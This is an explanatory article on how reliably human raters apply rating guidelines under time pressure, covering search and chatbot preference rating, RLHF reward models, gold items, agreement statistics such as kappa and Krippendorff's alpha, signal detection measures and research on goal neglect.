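# Do human raters apply their guidelines reliably under time pressure?

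## What are raters asked to do, and how much time do they get?

Companies and researchers pay or recruit human raters to judge items such as search results, images, product listings or an AI chatbot's answers against written instructions, known as the guideline. Raters are also called annotators, labellers or assessors. Developers use raters' labels to train AI systems and to measure how well those systems work, so a mistake that many raters share can end up in a product or in its published score.

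Raters often work fast and judge the same kind of item many times a day. Under those conditions, a rater may lapse, that is, fail to apply a rule they know. How common lapses are, and how much speed contributes to them, depends a good deal on what raters have to do in the few minutes they have for each item.

### Rating search results

About 16,000 people, all paid by outside vendors, rate search results for Google, according to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026), which takes the figure from an overview Google published in 2023. Before they start, Google expects them to read its guidelines, which run to 182 pages in the September 2025 edition, and take a test on them.

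For each task, the rater gets a query, a location and the search engine's results, and gives two kinds of rating. Page Quality, from Lowest to Highest, reflects how well a page achieves its purpose. Needs Met, from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets, reflects how well a result serves someone who typed that query. An excellent page on the wrong subject gets a high Page Quality rating but a low Needs Met rating. Google tells raters in its *General Guidelines* (2025) to keep their own opinions, religious beliefs and political views out of the ratings, and to consider the reputation of the website and of whoever made the content. Checking reputation means leaving the page and searching for what other people write about them, so a conscientious rating is slow.

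Google pools ratings, so no single one moves a page up or down. Pandu Nayak, then its vice-president of search, told a US federal court that ratings feed a measure called information satisfaction, which runs from 0 to 100. He estimated that losing all of Wikipedia would lower the score by about half a point. If he is right, most of the changes that engineers hope to detect must be tiny on that scale, and a modest error shared among raters might be enough to hide one.

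### Comparing two chatbot answers

Raters also compare two sets of search results side by side, one with a proposed change and one without. Google reports 124,942 such experiments, which Rijo dates to 2023. Preference comparisons, in which a rater judges which of two AI responses is better, use much the same format.

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot how many paracetamol tablets an adult may take in a day, and a rater sees the prompt and two responses. Response A is warm, neatly laid out and confident in tone. It gives the limit as twelve 500-milligram tablets and ends with a reminder to follow the leaflet in the packet. Response B, in two flat sentences, gives the limit as eight, the standard figure for adults, but doesn't mention that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. The guideline, also invented, requires raters to check any figure a user might act on and to rank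 a response with a serious error below one without, however well it reads.

The rater reads the prompt and both responses, looks up the limit, judges both responses against the guideline and picks a point on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". On some projects, the rater also writes a sentence justifying the choice. The platform stores the prompt, the responses and the choice, often with the rater's identity and the time taken. Looking things up takes most of the time, but the stored choice doesn't show whether the rater did it.

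In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer uses many such records to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a number, *r*. In the usual formulation, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), which is 50% when the numbers are equal and about 73% when A's number is higher by one. Training adjusts the numbers so that the predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, and the developer then adjusts the chatbot towards responses with high numbers. If the label in the paracetamol case is "A better", training slightly raises the number for the response with the dangerous dose. One record among thousands has little effect, and random slips by different raters partly cancel out. But if a confident tone leads most raters to make the same mistake, the errors don't cancel out, and the reward model learns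 the mistake as if it were a preference. For a published score, the developer can skip the reward model and calculate the share of comparisons that one chatbot wins against another.

### Where the time pressure comes from

A rater may decide sooner than they otherwise would because they have a hard time limit, have a production target, are paid per item, or choose to work quickly. These causes often occur together, but they work differently.

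Some tasks have a hard time limit and close when it runs out. Salomons (2026), in *digital boss*, describes online AI training work in which the tool timed out and gave the task to someone else if he took too long. He had come from a government job where he told staff to double- and triple-check, and he did not think he was slow. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study by the Alphabet workers' union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, includes a similar account from a former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI. On some projects, a task expired after an hour and the worker was paid nothing for that hour.

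Unlike those workers' accounts, the shortest documented limit comes from company documents. OSnews quotes a 2023 Bloomberg report that instructions for Google's contract raters set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing a chatbot's answer. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* reports that, under some guidelines for Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, raters were to judge answers from their current knowledge or a quick web search and did not need to do a rigorous fact check. One training example concerned the dose of a blood pressure drug, and a rater who let a wrong dose through under that guideline may still have followed it exactly.

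A production target sets how many items an annotator must finish in a given period, without a time limit on each one. For *Making Data Work Count* (2023), Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues spent 160 hours observing annotators at two outsourcing centres in India in the summer of 2022. Team leaders called out each passing hour, and on one project annotators had to finish 25 items in the hour, or one every two minutes and 24 seconds, before they could go to lunch. Where tasks arrived unevenly, the centre tracked average handling time instead, and a daily report coloured each annotator green or red against a client-approved baseline. These annotators matched products and checked shopping carts on video, so their speeds are weak evidence of how fast people do chatbot work.

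In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey of 160 US data workers, which ran between April and July 2025, 69% had to meet an "average estimated time" per task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The researchers found respondents through social media and worker networks, which probably drew in people with grievances. Nobody checked the respondents' labels, so the answers show only what workers believe about accuracy. One worker on Google projects described fact-checking all day with five minutes per task and close monitoring of the time. Another recalled a manager who told raters to get their times down or lose their jobs.

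Raters paid per item can take longer, but they aren't paid for the extra time. A price per task also doesn't show how long the task takes, and The Nation has pointed out that even well-meaning employers underestimate this when they have never done the work. Hourly pay can become pay per item if the employer caps the hours it recognises. A rater at Telus, one of Google's vendors, told AWU-CWA and TechEquity about having five minutes to check YouTube videos that might last three hours. As that rater understood the system, ten minutes of checking would earn five minutes' pay. In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert working on a contract for a leading AI lab says the client sharply cut the time per task partway through and withheld pay for overruns.

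Raters can also hurry by choice, out of boredom or a wish to be done, even when they have no timer, no target and a fixed wage. This kind of haste is poorly documented because reports on working conditions mostly cover what employers impose.

Workers' testimony suggests that the time per item has been shrinking. Infobae's *Las plataformas que entrenan IA contratan a médicos y abogados* (2026) summarises an essay by Julián Posada, a researcher at Yale, who cites interviews by the journalist Josh Dzieza with more than 30 platform workers. Nearly all of them described rising demands, less time per task and falling pay. Infobae's account is third-hand, and no company has released figures that could confirm or refute it. Scale AI and its co-defendants agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle a Californian lawsuit over unpaid wages and expenses, but they deny breaking the law and maintain that the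 workers were independent contractors. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters for Google's Gemini models, declined to comment to The Nation (2025).

### How a target gets set

Target times usually start from a short trial, which *Making Data Work Count* describes most fully. When a new type of task arrives, a team works on a sample for about an hour, the manager averages how many items each person finished, and the client approves that number or pushes for a higher one. On one mapping project, the trial gave 50 items an hour and the client wanted 60 to 70, which would cut the time per item from 72 seconds to between 51 and 60.

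*Whose AI Dream?* (2022), a study based on interviews with annotators and industry experts, describes a variant of the trial in which the company has its best, average and worst performers work through a random sample. It also reports that companies commonly raised the target as soon as most annotators could reach it. This keeps the target near the limit of what annotators can manage, regardless of the trial's results.

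Managers at the Indian centres knew well that the one-hour trial also fails to account for fatigue, since annotators see fresh material in the trial but then do the same task all day for weeks. A senior manager told Chandhiramowuli and colleagues that clients do not acknowledge this fatigue and that annotators cannot keep up the first hour's pace.

Some of the resulting harm doesn't appear as wrong labels, because raters skip tasks. More than 60% of the American respondents at least occasionally skipped tasks or escalated them because the estimated time was too short, and 33% did so frequently every week. The Indian annotators skipped ambiguous items because these threatened their accuracy scores. When one of them was unsure whether a product was a film or a video game, a colleague advised, "If our accuracy drops, they will call for a meeting and lecture us!" The hard items then drop out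 of the data, and the remaining labels overstate how well the raters can apply the guideline.

### Five reasons for a wrong or disputed label

Suppose the stored label in the paracetamol case is "A better", which favours the response with the dangerous dose. Haste is an obvious possible cause, but there are others.

The rule may have been unclear. The guideline doesn't define "serious", though a serious error can decide the comparison. Response A includes a reminder to follow the leaflet, and a careful rater could conclude that this makes up for the mistake. One AI fact checker in Florida, quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, guessed that poor instructions account for 75% of all poor or unusable work. The same worker described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession.

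The rater may also have misunderstood a clear rule, perhaps by assuming that the duty to check figures applied to fact-checking tasks and not to comparisons. Training should prevent such misunderstandings. In the American survey, 15% of respondents called their training highly effective and 36% called it not effective. Only 13% said they had been adequately trained for every task they were given.

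A rater who does look up the limit may still lack the expertise to apply it, for example if they find figures for tablets of several strengths and cannot tell which is relevant. Google used to let raters of Gemini's answers skip prompts if they lacked critical expertise, such as in coding or mathematics. In December 2024 it reportedly told them to stop skipping prompts that need specialist knowledge and instead "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note about the gap. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both instructions from internal guidance that TechCrunch saw. Google replied that raters give useful feedback on style and format as well as content, and that their ratings do not directly affect its algorithms but help, in aggregate, to measure how well its systems work. That is a fair answer if raters score format and accuracy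 separately, but if they must give one overall preference, a preference based on layout can be mistaken for a judgement of medical accuracy.

Or the rater may have had a lapse. They know that figures need checking and how to check them, but the timer shows forty seconds and response A reads well, so they choose it without checking.

Reasonable disagreement produces a disputed label rather than a wrong one. For example, two raters both find the bad dose and apply the rule. One records B as much better, while the other records it as only slightly better because it doesn't mention cold remedies. They might still disagree if they had more time.

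Only the lapse is a failure to apply a known rule. But the unclear rule, the misunderstanding, the missing expertise and the lapse all produced the same label, "A better", so the label alone does not show what caused the error. More time might have prevented the lapse, and perhaps helped the rater who was puzzling over tablet strengths, but it would have done little about an undefined word. Agreement scores between raters and gold items, which have predetermined correct labels, can reveal a problem without explaining it. To count an error as a lapse, an investigator also needs evidence that the rater knew the rule and could apply it.

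## How can one tell whether raters are applying the guideline?

A manager who suspects that raters are letting dangerous doses through, as in the paracetamol example, usually has only their labels to go on. The manager can compare those labels with answers settled in advance, with other raters' labels for the same items, or with the labels the same rater gave some weeks earlier. Counting missed violations and false alarms separately also helps. Each of these checks catches only some failures.

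### Accuracy on gold items

A platform usually mixes gold items into ordinary work and counts how many the rater gets right. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the methods, ranks this among the most objective ways to measure a worker's performance, but also reports that gold labels are difficult and costly to produce. That cost is a reason to use few gold items, which makes the estimate of a rater's accuracy imprecise.

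Suppose a rater gets 45 out of 50 gold items right. The score is 90%, but a different 50 items might have given 84% or 94%. The Wilson interval is a standard way to put a range around such a score. For *n* items and a share *p* answered correctly, it runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here the range is about 79% to 96%. With four times as many items and the same share correct (180 out of 200), it narrows to about 85% to 93%.

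Because of this imprecision, a pass mark will lead to wrong decisions about some raters. If a project requires 45 out of 50, a rater whose true accuracy is 85% passes about 22% of the time, while one whose true accuracy is 90% fails about 38% of the time. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) reports a rule of thumb from earlier research that the number of gold items should be the square root of the number of labels the worker provides. By that rule, 50 gold items would be enough for someone who labels 2,500 items, but the interval would still be 17 points wide.

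The proportion of gold items that contain a violation matters as much as the number of items. If only five of the 50 contain a violation, a rater who never flags anything also scores 45 out of 50.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied how to choose gold items for preference comparisons, where many pairs have no clearly correct answer. They argue that a gold item should have the same format as the ordinary items and a nearly certain answer. If the answer is close to 50/50, a rater who disagrees with it may have thought hard or clicked at random. They propose using a few tens of gold items, or up to a hundred, and selecting the pairs for which a reward model's predicted preference is furthest from 50%. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model's prediction matched the human label for more than 90% of the tenth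 of pairs with the most certain predictions.

This method is cheap, and Liu and colleagues suggest that human experts could filter the results. But it probably favours easy pairs. A reward model might have low confidence on the paracetamol pair, where the better-written response has the dangerous dose, and the pair would then never become a gold item. Worse, if the model had learned from hurried raters to score a confident tone highly, it might assign high confidence to the wrong answer. A rater could do very well on a gold set built this way and still lapse often on the items that need checking.

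### Who decides the gold label

The person who sets the gold labels, which are treated as correct, can make mistakes too. If one gold label in 20 is wrong, a rater who applies the guideline perfectly scores 95%, and a rater who makes exactly the same mistakes as that person scores 100%.

It is sometimes hard to tell whether raters are applying a guideline because nobody has decided what the rating is for. In the Hindustan Times, the software engineer Spurthi Tallam describes a chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the eligibility rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who followed it would apply too late. Tallam argues that before anyone counts passes and failures, someone in authority has to decide what the answer should help the citizen do, and that this should not be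 left to a majority vote among contractors. An official can check whether the answer quotes the rule correctly, but a citizen is better placed to notice that the instructions are impossible to follow.

In the paracetamol case, whoever writes the gold label must decide whether the reminder to follow the leaflet makes the wrong dose less serious. If they decide it doesn't, they should state this in the guideline as well as in the answer key. Otherwise raters will be marked down for failing to guess an unstated interpretation, and these errors will be counted together with lapses.

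For some judgements, no one is entitled to set a single correct label. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) places tasks on a three-level scale. Counting how often a name appears in a document has one right answer, so a disagreement means that somebody miscounted. Classifying an image follows rules that a guideline can state fairly well, though some images are ambiguous. Identifying sexist or political language draws on raters' own experience and beliefs, so Kraus and Kroll treat much of the disagreement there as information worth keeping. Gold items suit the counting task best. On the language task, a rater's score on gold items may mostly reflect how closely their views resemble those of the person who set the labels.

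### Whether raters recognise the test

A rater's score on gold items is a good guide to their ordinary work only if they treat both kinds of item the same way. When the pool of gold items is small, the items repeat, and *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* notes that workers flag the repeats. A rater who recognises the gold items can check them carefully and rush through the rest.

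Liu and colleagues compared disguised and obvious gold items with 90 paid annotators recruited through the website Prolific. The disguised items were ordinary-looking pairs picked by the reward model, and the obvious ones contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The researchers then compared annotators who got every gold item right with those who missed at least one, measuring each group's accuracy on the remaining items. The gap in accuracy was wider with the disguised items, so these were better at identifying careful annotators. The obvious items were also easier, though, because annotators only had to follow a one-line instruction, so the experiment can't show whether they worked less well because they were easy or because they were recognisable.

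Hospitals have the same problem when they check whether staff clean their hands. The 2022 update of the *SHEA/IDSA/APIC Practice Recommendation*, guidance from three American infection-control bodies, advises against using open observation to measure how often staff do so during routine care, because people behave differently when they know someone is watching. *Observe Before You Leap*, an article on research methods, cites a study that put motion sensors inside bars of soap and found 35% more handwashing when an observer was present. That figure doesn't carry over to raters, because washing hands is simpler than rating a chatbot's answer. But raters who know the guideline can also decide when to make the effort, so they probably behave differently when watched too.

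A test that raters recognise is still useful because it shows what they can do when they try, but a hidden test comes closer to showing what they usually do. If a rater scores 96% on gold items they recognise and 80% on comparable ones they don't, the gap probably isn't due to not knowing the rules.

Hidden tests also affect how hard people work. Liu and colleagues modelled an annotator who weighs a bonus for passing against the effort of being careful. As the number of gold items grows, the test measures effort more precisely, and the annotator does best by working just hard enough to pass. A real rater with a production target and a known pass mark has reason to do roughly the same, even though real raters don't make this calculation.

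### Agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement is easy to measure because it needs no gold labels. Two or more raters judge the same items, and the analyst counts how often their labels match. However, the raw percentage can be misleading when violations are rare.

Suppose two raters check 1,000 chatbot answers for dangerous advice. Both flag 30 of the answers, each flags 20 more that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 930. They agree on 960 answers, or 96%. But each rater flags only 5% of answers, so they would agree 90.5% of the time even if they flagged at random at that rate. Both would pass an answer 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the time, and both would flag it 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time.

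Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. In the example, kappa is (0.96 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.58. So the raters achieved a little more than half of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. The estimate is also rough. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 0.71, even with 1,000 items.

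Several other scores use the same formula, or an equivalent one, but calculate chance agreement differently.

| Score | Number of raters | Basis for chance agreement | Chance agreement in the example | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Each rater's own rate of using each label | 90.5% | 0.58 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more, with the same number of ratings for every item | All raters' labels pooled | 90.5% | 0.58 |
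| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more, even if some skip items | All labels pooled, with a small-sample correction | 90.5% | 0.58 |
| Randolph's kappa | Two or more, with the same number of ratings for every item | Every label equally likely | 50% | 0.92 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups by counting the pairs of raters who agree. If three of five raters flag an item and two pass it, four of the ten possible pairs agree, so observed agreement on that item is 40%. The analyst averages this over all items and then corrects for chance agreement.

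Krippendorff's alpha starts from how much raters disagree. The analyst divides the disagreement found in the labels (D_o) by the amount that chance alone would produce (D_e), then subtracts the result from 1, so alpha is 1 − D_o/D_e. The analyst can choose how much each disagreement counts. On a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", two raters who differ by one point can count as closer than two who pick opposite ends. Alpha can also be calculated when labels are missing, which is useful where raters skip items. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these scores, describes alpha as mathematically equivalent to Cohen's kappa when two raters label every item with simple categories, but the two scores can differ slightly. If one rater flags 80 items out of 1,000 and the other flags only 20 of those 80, Cohen's kappa is about 0.38 and alpha is about 0.37.

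Randolph's kappa is much higher in the example because it assumes that random raters would flag half of all answers. This makes sense if raters don't know how common violations are, but they soon learn that most answers are fine. Two raters who each flagged a random 5% of answers without reading them would get a Randolph's kappa of about 0.81 and a Cohen's kappa of 0. If a report gives "kappa = 0.8" without naming the version, readers therefore can't tell whether the raters agreed closely or only by chance.

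Researchers also argue about the opposite problem, that Cohen's kappa can look too low when nearly all items belong in one category. James recommends matching the score to the task and reporting a confidence interval. For rare violations, it also helps to look at each label separately, as the documentation for GATE, a text-analysis toolkit, suggests. In the example, when one rater flags an answer, the other also flags it only 60% of the time (30 out of 50). When one passes an answer, the other also passes it about 98% of the time. For someone who mainly wants to catch dangerous advice, the 60% is more informative than the 96% overall agreement or the kappa of 0.58.

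### When raters agree and are wrong

Suppose the same two raters check another 1,000 answers under a guideline that forbids both abusive language and wrong medical doses. Forty answers are abusive and 60 others give a wrong dose. Both raters forget the rule about doses and flag only the 40 abusive answers, so their agreement is 100% and their kappa is 1, though they have missed 60 of the 100 violations. If a third rater joins and does check doses, the team's agreement falls, and a manager who looks only at agreement might send that rater for retraining.

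Agreement between raters is evidence of reliability (the labels are consistent), but it can't establish validity (the labels measure what they are supposed to measure). Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programmes into categories of violence. The researchers concentrated on getting their coders to agree, and succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, and few viewers would have grouped the two together.

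James, drawing on earlier research, warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements and may raise agreement for the wrong reasons. Raters in a hurry might all rely on whatever is quickest to see, such as length, layout or tone, and so agree more than they would if each had looked up the dose. If a company shortens the time per task and agreement holds steady or rises, that is weak evidence that the quality of the ratings has not fallen.

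Shared errors also do more damage later. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), tested a common rule of thumb that data with a kappa of 0.8 is sound and data between 0.67 and 0.8 is tolerable. They simulated 3,000 items with known correct labels, added errors of different kinds and amounts, and trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items. They tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted labels and the true ones.

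When the errors were random, the network mostly didn't learn them, and it scored higher against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. When the simulated coder overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Below a certain kappa, the network then looked more accurate than it was, because the test labels contained the same bias. That threshold was about 0.55 when the real pattern in the data was very strong, but could be above 0.8 when the pattern was weak. The simulation used five labels and a single feature, a far simpler task than rating a chatbot's answer, so its thresholds don't transfer to reward models. The mechanism is the same as in the paracetamol example, where many raters favoured the confident response, and a test set labelled by those raters would have hidden the problem.

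Reidsma and Carletta suggest looking for patterns in raters' disagreements as well as counting them. If one rater's choices on the disputed items predict the other's, the errors have a pattern that a model can learn. This check helps only when raters have different habits, because errors that all raters share don't produce disagreements.

### Asking the same rater twice

Test-retest consistency measures how often a rater gives an item the same label as before. It can reveal intermittent lapses. Suppose a rater misses a random 20% of wrong doses on each pass. Over two passes, the rater gives different labels to 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the wrong doses. But if wrong doses make up 5% of the work and the rater always passes correct ones, only 1.6% of all labels change, and overall consistency is 98.4%. As with agreement, the analyst has to look at the violations separately.

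Test-retest consistency is no better than agreement at catching a rule that a rater has dropped altogether, because a rater who never checks doses is perfectly consistent. It can catch the change if the first round took place before the rater dropped the rule. *Reliability and Validity Assessment of the Observation of Human-Animal Interaction for Research*, which tests a method for coding people's behaviour around animals, uses repeated coding this way to detect drift and decide when coders need retraining.

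If the rounds are a few minutes apart, the rater may simply remember the first answer. If they are a year apart, the rater's understanding or the guideline may have changed for good reasons.

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) proposed explaining why labels vary by measuring both whether raters agree with each other and whether they agree with themselves. If raters agree with themselves but not with each other, they probably hold different but stable views. If they agree neither with themselves nor with each other, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the raters were careless. High agreement of both kinds suggests that the item is straightforward. Abercrombie and colleagues didn't expect to see many items on which raters agree with each other but not with themselves.

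The researchers then tried this on four language tasks with 16 crowdworkers, who changed about a quarter of their answers when they came back after two weeks. Two experts labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but the researchers found no significant relationship between these labels and the patterns of agreement. This was a weak test, because the experts agreed so little with each other about the labels, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task. Their disagreement suggests that even trained people find it hard to tell an ambiguous item from a subjective one by reading it.

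### Hits, false alarms and the flagging threshold

A single accuracy score combines two kinds of error that have different consequences. If a rater misses a dangerous dose, users may receive it. If the rater flags a good answer, the developer may train the chatbot to avoid harmless advice. The hit rate is the share of real violations that the rater flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of acceptable items flagged.

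Neither is enough alone, because a rater can reach a hit rate of 100% by flagging everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect faint signals, combines the two. In its simplest form, each item gives the rater an impression of how wrong it is. Impressions of acceptable items form one bell curve, and impressions of violations form another of the same width but centered higher. The curves overlap, so some acceptable items look worse than some violations. The rater picks a threshold and flags everything above it.

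Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate).

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A rater who flags 70% of violations and 5% of acceptable answers has a d′ of 0.52 − (−1.64), or about 2.17. A rater who flags violations and acceptable answers equally often has a d′ of 0. The measure of the threshold, *c*, is −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. For the first rater, *c* is about 0.56, and a positive value means the rater is reluctant to flag.

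In this theory, a rater's labels can change greatly even if the rater gets no better or worse at telling violations from acceptable answers. If a manager complains about missed violations, the rater might lower their threshold until they flag 20% of acceptable answers, which would raise their hit rate from 70% to about 91%. If the manager complains about false alarms, the rater might raise the threshold until they flag only 1% of acceptable answers, and their hit rate would fall to about 44%. In all three cases, d′ is 2.17. A fall in the hit rate after a speed-up might therefore mean that raters can no longer tell violations from acceptable answers, or that they now flag only the most obvious violations. The false alarm rate helps to show which explanation is right.

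The method also works for preference comparisons. To check whether a confident tone sways a rater, an analyst can take gold pairs in which one response sounds more confident, and calculate how often the rater picks that response when it is correct and how often when it is wrong. A rater who picks it 80% of the time in both cases has a d′ of 0, because the choice doesn't depend on whether the response is correct.

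Measuring d′ takes a lot of gold items. If a test contains only five violations and the rater catches four, the 95% Wilson interval for the hit rate runs from about 38% to 96%. If the rater has no false alarms, z(0) is infinite, so analysts usually add half an item to each count.

The bell curves may also describe lapses poorly. A rater who looks up 70% of doses and skips the other 30% sees clearly which of the checked doses are wrong but knows nothing about the rest, rather than having a fainter impression of every wrong dose. Urging this rater to flag more readily would produce more false alarms without catching many more wrong doses, because the rater can only identify those by checking. So d′ can still summarise how well the rater did, but it may poorly predict the effect of changing the threshold.

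### What rating errors do to a comparison of two models

Developers often have raters check answers from two models and then compare the failure rates. If a model really fails on a share *p* of its answers, the rate that raters report is

p × hit rate + (1 − p) × false alarm rate.

Suppose the first model fails 10% of the time and the second 20%, and that raters catch 70% of failures and wrongly flag 5% of good answers. Raters then report a failure rate of 0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 11.5% for the first model and 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 18% for the second. The reported gap is 6.5 points instead of the true ten, but the first model still has the lower reported failure rate.

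Now suppose the second model writes more fluently, so its mistakes are harder to spot and raters catch only 40% of them. Its reported failure rate becomes 0.20 × 0.40 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 12%. It fails twice as often as the first model but now looks only about half a percentage point worse. If raters caught 37.5% of its failures, the two models would tie. At 30%, its reported rate would be 10%, and it would look better than the first model.

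If raters make equal errors on both models, a developer can mostly compensate by paying for more data. With perfect raters, a developer would need about 200 answers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the real gap at the usual 5% significance level. With the 6.5-point gap, this rises to about 460. With the half-point gap, it rises to about 65,000, but more data would then only give a more precise estimate of a misleading difference.

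If the hit and false alarm rates are known, the developer can estimate the true failure rate by subtracting the false alarm rate from the reported rate and dividing by the difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate. For the first model, (0.115 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) correctly gives 10%. But a developer who assumes that raters also catch 70% of the second model's failures would calculate a failure rate of about 10.8% when the true rate is 20%. The gold items therefore need to include enough of each model's own failures to estimate a separate hit rate for that model. Gold items collected from an older, clumsier chatbot would probably make raters look better at catching a new model's errors than they are. Having several raters judge each answer helps only to the extent that they miss different failures.

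### Telling a lapse from an unclear rule

All of these measures can show that raters made errors, but the right fix depends on the cause. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a classification that separates sloppy annotation from ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Lapses belong mostly under sloppy annotation, though the term is harsh for raters who are short of time.

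An investigator can start by asking a rater about the rule to find out whether they knew it. Suppose the rater labelled the paracetamol pair "A better". Without mentioning that label, the investigator asks what the guideline requires when a response contains a figure that a user might act on. The rater then judges the pair again with no time limit.

If the rater states the rule correctly and now chooses B, the first label was probably a lapse. A rater who thinks the duty to check figures applies only to fact-checking tasks has misunderstood the rule, and if many raters say the same thing, the wording probably caused the misunderstanding. Some raters will state the rule correctly and choose A again, and the investigator then has to ask why. One might say they couldn't work out which tablet strength applied, which suggests they lack the expertise. Another might say the reminder about the leaflet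 makes up for the error, which suggests the problem is that the guideline doesn't define "serious". If careful raters with plenty of time still disagree about the pair, the guideline doesn't settle which response is better.

Some evidence suggests that having annotators judge items again can separate slips from real disagreements. Beigman Klebanov, Beigman and Diermeier (2008), in *Analyzing Disagreements*, had nine people mark metaphors in 151 British newspaper articles. In this task, a metaphor that someone overlooked looks the same as one they considered and rejected. The researchers picked out the metaphors that at least four people had marked, which was very unlikely to happen by chance. Weeks later, they showed seven of the annotators these markings, mixed with others placed at random, and asked them to accept or reject each one. Annotators accepted 91% of the metaphors they had originally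 missed, so most of the misses were probably slips of attention. They accepted only 6% of the random markings, so they weren't simply agreeing with whatever they saw.

Annotators also rejected few of their own earlier markings (4%) when others had marked the same metaphor, but they rejected 23% when only one or two people had marked it. Those 23% may have been mistakes, or cases that the annotators found hard to decide. A second look is easier to interpret when there is independent evidence of the violation.

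In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation made sense, including their own, and upheld 88.6% of their own. The researchers counted a label as an error only if every annotator who had given it for that item rejected their own explanations for it. Counting only the labels that annotators still upheld raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50. Much disagreement remained, as the researchers expected, because they had deliberately chosen sentences that people read in different ways.

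The annotators saw their colleagues' explanations alongside their own, so some may have changed their minds because a colleague had a better argument. An investigator looking for lapses should have the rater judge the item again before seeing anyone else's view. Mixing in items the rater got right the first time also helps, since a rater who sees only their mistakes will soon guess that every label needs changing.

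Even then, a corrected label doesn't show that time pressure caused the lapse. Asking a rater to state a rule also reminds them of it, and the reminder alone might have led them to correct the label, even under the original deadline. The investigator can test this by asking every rater to state the rule and then judge the items again, with a random half given no time limit and the rest given the original deadline. If both groups correct their labels equally often, the raters probably needed the reminder more than the extra time.

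## Why do people break rules they know?

A rater who can recite the rule about checking doses may still approve a wrong dose, and lack of time is only one possible reason. Psychologists have produced similar lapses in healthy adults, using tasks that have only a few rules and take seconds to complete. Most of these tasks use letters, digits or pictures, so they can suggest why raters lapse but not how often.

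### Knowing a rule without acting on it

Some people can state a rule but make no attempt to follow it, which psychologists call goal neglect. John Duncan and colleagues devised the standard test for it in the 1990s. They designed the test for patients with frontal lobe damage, but found that some healthy people neglected the rule too.

Each trial starts with the words "WATCH LEFT" or "WATCH RIGHT". Ten pairs of characters then flash up side by side, one pair every 0.4 seconds. Some pairs are letters and others are numbers, and the participant has to read aloud the letters on the instructed side and ignore the numbers. After the tenth pair, a plus or minus sign appears for a fifth of a second. A plus means the participant should watch the right side from then on, and a minus means the left, regardless of where they started. Three more pairs follow. The sign requires a switch of sides on half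 the trials.

In *Inattention, Working Memory, and Goal Neglect in a Community Sample*, Elisa, Balaguer-Ballester and Parris (2016) gave this test to 66 young adults. Each participant had to describe the plus-and-minus rule correctly before starting, and all of them could still repeat it between blocks of trials. Paper labels reading PLUS and MINUS also lay on the matching sides of the desk.

The researchers scored the 36 trials in nine sets of four. Participants passed a set if they got at least one switch trial and one stay trial right, so someone who ignored every sign would have scored zero. The average was 7 out of 9 and the lowest score was 1. Most people therefore followed the rule most of the time, but a few hardly followed it even though they knew it. Some failures may have come from missing the sign rather than neglecting the rule, since the sign is brief and the score doesn't show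 whether the participant saw it.

Duncan's group later investigated what makes neglect more likely. According to Elisa and colleagues, the total complexity of people's instructions explained it, but the amount they had to do at any one moment did not. Duncan's group proposed that people turn the instructions for a new task into a mental plan, or task model, whose parts compete for limited space. A person can still recall a rule that loses out, but the plus sign no longer prompts them to act on it. On this account, an extra instruction can increase neglect of the others even on trials where it doesn't apply, because it still takes up space in the plan.

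A company that adds a rule to its guideline after every embarrassing error might therefore make raters less likely to follow the older rules. But the people in these experiments had only just learned the task. Raters may use a guideline for months, and with practice the rules probably interfere with each other less.

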